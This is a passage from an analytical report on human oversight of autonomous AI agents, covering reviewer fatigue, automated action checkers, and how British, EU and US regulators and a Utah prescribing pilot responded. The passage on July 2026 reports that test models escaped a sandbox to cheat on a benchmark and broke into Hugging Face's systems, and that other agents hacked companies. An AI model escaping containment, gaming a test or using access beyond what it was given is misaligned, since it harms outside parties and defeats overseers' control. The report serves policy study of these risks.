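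| Separate roles and better incentives | The reviewer has no target for filling vacancies quickly | Professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness (Gaudeul and colleagues) |

None of this is a test of the proposals themselves, and nobody has tested all of them together on people who supervise agents at work.

Programmers who caught the hidden error spent 10.8 minutes on the job, while those who missed it spent 5.8. This difference is weaker evidence for giving reviewers more time than it first appears, because some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the error. The finding about deliberation in recruitment is better evidence.

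Planted errors seem the most useful item for an employer who wants to know whether its supervisor is effective, because they would replace the guess of 30% with a measured catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could turn against the employee. A supervisor who knows about the test may also learn to spot only the planted applications.

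Good review also takes a lot of work. If the employee had to judge all 400 applications before seeing the agent's ranking, the employer would have little reason to keep the agent. The employee could instead judge a random sample of 30, which would at least show how often the employee and the agent disagree.

### Let another machine check

Anthropic has addressed reviewer fatigue differently, by having a second AI system check each of the agent's actions. This system blocks risky actions and sometimes asks the user to decide. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic found that the system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly approved, and that it didn't get worse as sessions grew longer.

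Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

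An automated check suits recognisably destructive commands. It less clearly helps a rejected applicant, because a checker built on a similar model might accept the career-gap rule just as the agent did.

A person still has to decide whether to approve the actions that the checker refers. In the second group of Yan's experiment, the model always referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time.

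## How regulators have treated deployed agents

If neither the employee nor a second AI system reliably catches the agent's mistakes, a regulator can still hold the employer responsible for them afterwards. It can publish its view of what the law requires, send a company questions, order a change or impose a fine. So far, regulators in Britain, the EU and the United States have responded to autonomous agents almost entirely with statements and questions.

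### The escapes of July 2026

Many of the questions arose from incidents in July 2026 that Kate O'Flaherty (2026) describes for the International Bar Association. Models that OpenAI was testing used a software flaw to escape their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They were trying to cheat on a benchmark, and they got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had hacked companies after mistakenly getting internet access during tests.

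The developers changed their practices quickly. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that monitors a model's actions and blocks apparent escape attempts. OpenAI promised more isolated sandboxes. Regulators announced enquiries that autumn, too late to have prompted Anthropic's pause, though fear of regulation may have contributed to it.

These agents were still in testing, so the incidents are weak evidence of how a regulator would treat an employer that bought a finished agent and let it reject 320 people.

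### Thirty requests for evidence

On 8 October 2026 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. It is acting under data protection law, which applies to organisations that handle personal data, however autonomous their software is. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The governance adviser Neely stressed the same day that the ICO had imposed no penalties and found nobody in breach (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*).

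After two years of scrutiny by the ICO, ten developers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek, had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. Stan lists clearer information, better ways for people to use their data rights, and tougher checks on the developers' safeguards. So a regulator can change what large AI companies do without fining them, but none of the listed changes limits what an agent may do by itself.

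The ICO also opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. The 37-page document covers data security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful processing, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The document isn't binding, but the ICO will use the answers to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and will take that code into account when it enforces the law.

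In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, Rijo counts 30 separate requests for evidence. They cover, among other things:

- tamper-evident logs, which show whether anyone, including the agent, has altered the record;
- six-part identifiers for agents;
- session isolation, which keeps information from one task out of another. *Example: an applicant mentions an illness in a cover letter, and the agent must not bring it up when it writes to a supplier.*

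An inspector could check any of these three far more easily than whether a human is "in control". A reliable log could also help a rejected applicant show that the agent marks applicants down for career gaps. But an employer could have all three and still let the agent reject everyone without a person reading any applications. Only the part on automated decisions deals directly with a person's role in the outcome.

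The ICO took a similar approach to advertising in November. *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report on AI agents that plan and buy online advertising, sets out how existing law applies and asks companies to "preserve meaningful user choice and control". This control presumably belongs to the people whose data the advertisers use. In the recruitment example, those people would be the applicants, whom most of the other formulas leave out.

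### Responsible as if for an employee

The ICO belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), together with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator, Ofcom. On 30 October the four regulators published a joint statement about personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. The statement covers their current work and how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents, according to the summary in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026).

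The four regulators had already agreed in March that British rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection apply to agents, as Rijo notes. Their new step, two weeks after the statement, was to write to ministers about what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

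That complaint shows how little regulators can compel with a joint statement. A driverless shuttle in Germany needs official approval before it can operate, but a company can launch a shopping agent in Britain without asking any of the four regulators. Loosemore also says that, to his knowledge, no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf, where a mistake may lose someone a benefit and not just lead to a bad purchase.

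The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) gives the clearest account of a deployer's responsibility. Under consumer law, a business is responsible for what its agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €200 million, more than three times the maximum for breaching the AI Act's oversight duties. The business may also have to compensate its customers.

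The CMA also tells businesses to make sure "there is a human in the loop". Under the 2019 European definition, that would mean a human could intervene in every decision cycle. The CMA's own examples require much less. For an agent that handles refunds, someone with appropriate experience should "regularly review" its exchanges with customers and correct its prompts if it gets the rules wrong. This is closer to human-on-the-loop. A company that took the phrase literally could easily set up far more supervision than the CMA had in mind, or decide that the requirement was impractical and not provide any supervision.

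Consumer law penalises wrong refund decisions whether a person or an agent approved them, so human oversight is a means of getting those decisions right. Suppose two shops use refund agents. At the first, a person approves every decision, but the agent refuses refunds for faulty goods and the person agrees with it. That shop has broken consumer law. At the second, nobody checks the agent's decisions for a month, and every customer gets the right refund. That shop has ignored the CMA's advice and taken a foolish risk, but its customers have lost nothing.

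None of this helps the 320 applicants, because they aren't the employer's customers.

### Brussels and Washington

In November 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

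The legal basis is the part of the AI Act that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, while the oversight duties in Article 14 don't apply yet. It can formally demand information and fine a company that refuses or gives false answers, but press reports don't make clear whether the November questions were a formal demand.

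The question about monitoring comes closest to human control, since nobody can oversee an agent whose behaviour they can't follow. The other questions are about security and risk management. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three organisations and several researchers and politicians asked the Commission to go further and follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, which the EU has too little capacity to verify.

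In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has reportedly opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the investigation covers the safety controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data, and the incidents outside sandboxes. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

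In 2024 Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, opposed penalising Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he considered the harm hypothetical. The FTC later cancelled its order against the company. By September 2026 he was arguing that blaming a tool does not excuse the person who used it. The two positions are consistent if he thinks the FTC should act only after actual harm, but the agency would then have little basis to act over an unsupervised agent until it hurt somebody.

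Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan treats this as a de facto national standard, under which companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised each task and with what permissions and limits. That is a lot to infer from a conference remark, which a court would not treat as a rule. Still, the ICO asked for much the same records two weeks later.

### Which laws reached agents first

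Data protection, consumer and security law could plausibly reach agents before any formula about human control does, because these laws already apply and are indifferent to how a product works. The official actions so far mostly fit that hypothesis:

| Authority | Date | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | March 2026 | Guidance | Consumer law |
| FTC | September 2026, as reported | Investigation | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices |
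| ICO | October 2026 | Enquiries and call for evidence | Data protection law |
| Four UK regulators | October and November 2026 | Joint statement and letter | Existing law in each regulator's field |
| European Commission | November 2026 | Questions | AI Act, duties for general-purpose models |

No authority in the table used "human-centric", "human-in-command" or "human determination" as its legal basis. Shanghai took firmer action than any of them in June, when it removed thousands of agents from platforms, but that action wasn't about human control either.

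This is less impressive than it looks, because legislators have postponed the AI Act's oversight duties for recruitment until December 2027, and authorities can't use them before then, even in cases they fit well.

Data protection law also contains a human-control rule. The largest penalty for software that made decisions about people was the Dutch regulator's fine on Uber, imposed for the lack of human intervention. Uber's software was hardly an agent in the present sense, but the rule would apply equally to the recruitment agent. Data protection law therefore addressed such systems first, and its rule on human decisions is the part most useful to the applicants.

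Security law fits the hypothesis worst. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly equipped for agents. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. The models' entry into Hugging Face was a break-in by any ordinary standard, but if nobody at OpenAI intended it, a prosecutor may have no one to charge.

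Six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States have jointly urged organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to refuse them broad access to sensitive data, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. This advice is closer to human-in-command than any of the actions in the table, because it concerns whether to give an agent the job at all. An employer that followed it would hesitate to give one agent access to both the applicants' files and the company's bank account. But the guidance is advisory, so nobody can fine an employer just for ignoring it.

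### What companies disclose

Outside researchers can look for signs of compliance even if regulators haven't yet tested it. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, documents 30 prominent agents using public material and correspondence with their developers. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than its underlying model.

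The index also found agents that run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. Approval settings varied by type of product. A person typically configures a business agent, which may then run whenever an event triggers it, with no one involved. The recruitment agent fits this pattern well, since a manager sets the criteria in January and each new application starts the process again.

Some of these agents may have an undocumented stop function, and the products have changed since the researchers examined them. But an overseer who has never been told how to stop an agent will not stop it quickly, and a buyer can't compare safety tests that the seller keeps private. The index also covers only what developers build and publish, so it can't show whether an employer has switched off the approvals.

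Evidence about employers is scarcer. The best comes from New York City, where since July 2023 employers that use automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants.

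That does not mean that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer whose recruiter glances at the tool's ranking can conclude that a human decides and publish nothing. The study coined the term "null compliance" for this result, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law or was never covered by it. The law is about bias audits, not control of agents, but any rule that stops applying when a human is involved risks the same problem.

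### A hundred prescriptions in Utah

Most of these authorities came to agents after somebody had already built or deployed them. Utah gave permission beforehand and attached human review to it. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

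1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

This approach moves from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight on a published schedule. It could count as control or as a planned withdrawal of control, depending on the purpose of the early stages.

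On the favourable reading, the first 100 cases are a test. The state doesn't yet know whether the system is safe, so it requires close review while it finds out, much as a hospital supervises a new doctor. Reviewing 100 cases intensively is also more realistic than approving prescriptions indefinitely, because people's attention fades quickly when they approve one request after another. The system can also choose only from a short list of topical treatments, a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

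On a sceptical reading, 100 cases show little about the system's error rate. If the system made a serious mistake for 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of seeing none in 100 patients. A clean first stage is therefore decent evidence that the error rate is below 3%, but little evidence that it is below 1%. With 500 clean cases, the corresponding limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every mistake, which the experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect.

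The stages, as Becker's describes them, also advance with the number of patients. A schedule based on results would advance only if the error rate stayed below a set figure, and would move back if the weekly sample turned up too many mistakes. If Utah is able and willing to return to full approval, it keeps something close to command even as the physician's role shrinks. But if nobody has decided what would trigger that return, the schedule is mainly a plan for phasing out the physician.

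The favourable reading seems better for acne creams, because the treatments are limited, a bad reaction is usually visible, and the patient can complain. The same schedule would suit the recruitment agent much less. At 320 rejections a month, it would pass its 500th in the second month, and from then on the employee would see only a sample. Applicants are also less likely than patients to discover a problem, because someone rejected over a career gap gets a polite email and never learns the reason.

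Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. Moving from renewals to new prescriptions, and perhaps from acne to more serious conditions, raises the problem with UNESCO's approach again, because each step is a limited decision to cede control and nobody has to approve their combined effect.

### Too new, or the wrong kind of rule?

No regulator in Britain, the EU or the United States appears to have fined a company for supervising an autonomous agent too little.

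One explanation is that it is too early for enforcement. The ICO closed its call for evidence only in November and has yet to write its code. The European Commission is inviting comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for the AI Act's fundamental rights assessments, which deployers will first need in December 2027, according to Uuk. Enforcement is slow even under old laws. French drivers complained about Uber in 2020, and the fine came in 2026. If a complaint about a recruitment agent took as long, an applicant who filed one today would get a decision in late 2032.

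The other reading is that the rules suit a different kind of machine, as Gardhouse and colleagues argue about Article 14. Stan reports that the ICO sees a related problem with the underlying models. The ICO thinks current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law at all, and it has raised this with the government. If developers can't comply with a rule, giving them more time won't solve the problem.

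Both readings predict a lack of fines, so the regulators' questions are more informative. The ICO and the FTC's chair independently asked for logs, the security agencies asked for narrow access, and the Commission asked what the developers had changed. As far as the published accounts show, none asked how many of an agent's actions a person had approved. This suggests that regulators have quietly stopped expecting step-by-step approval of agents, whatever "human in the loop" means in their guidance. But they don't seem to have given up on oversight, because the logs they asked for are useful only if someone reads them.

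A better test of the AI Act's oversight requirement will be possible after December 2027. Suppose an employer has a trained overseer and a working stop button, but its agent marks down applicants for career gaps and nobody notices for a year. A national authority could find that the oversight was not "effective" and fine the software company or the employer. If it decides instead that the requirements were met, the applicants will have to rely on data protection and discrimination law, which they could already have used in 2026.
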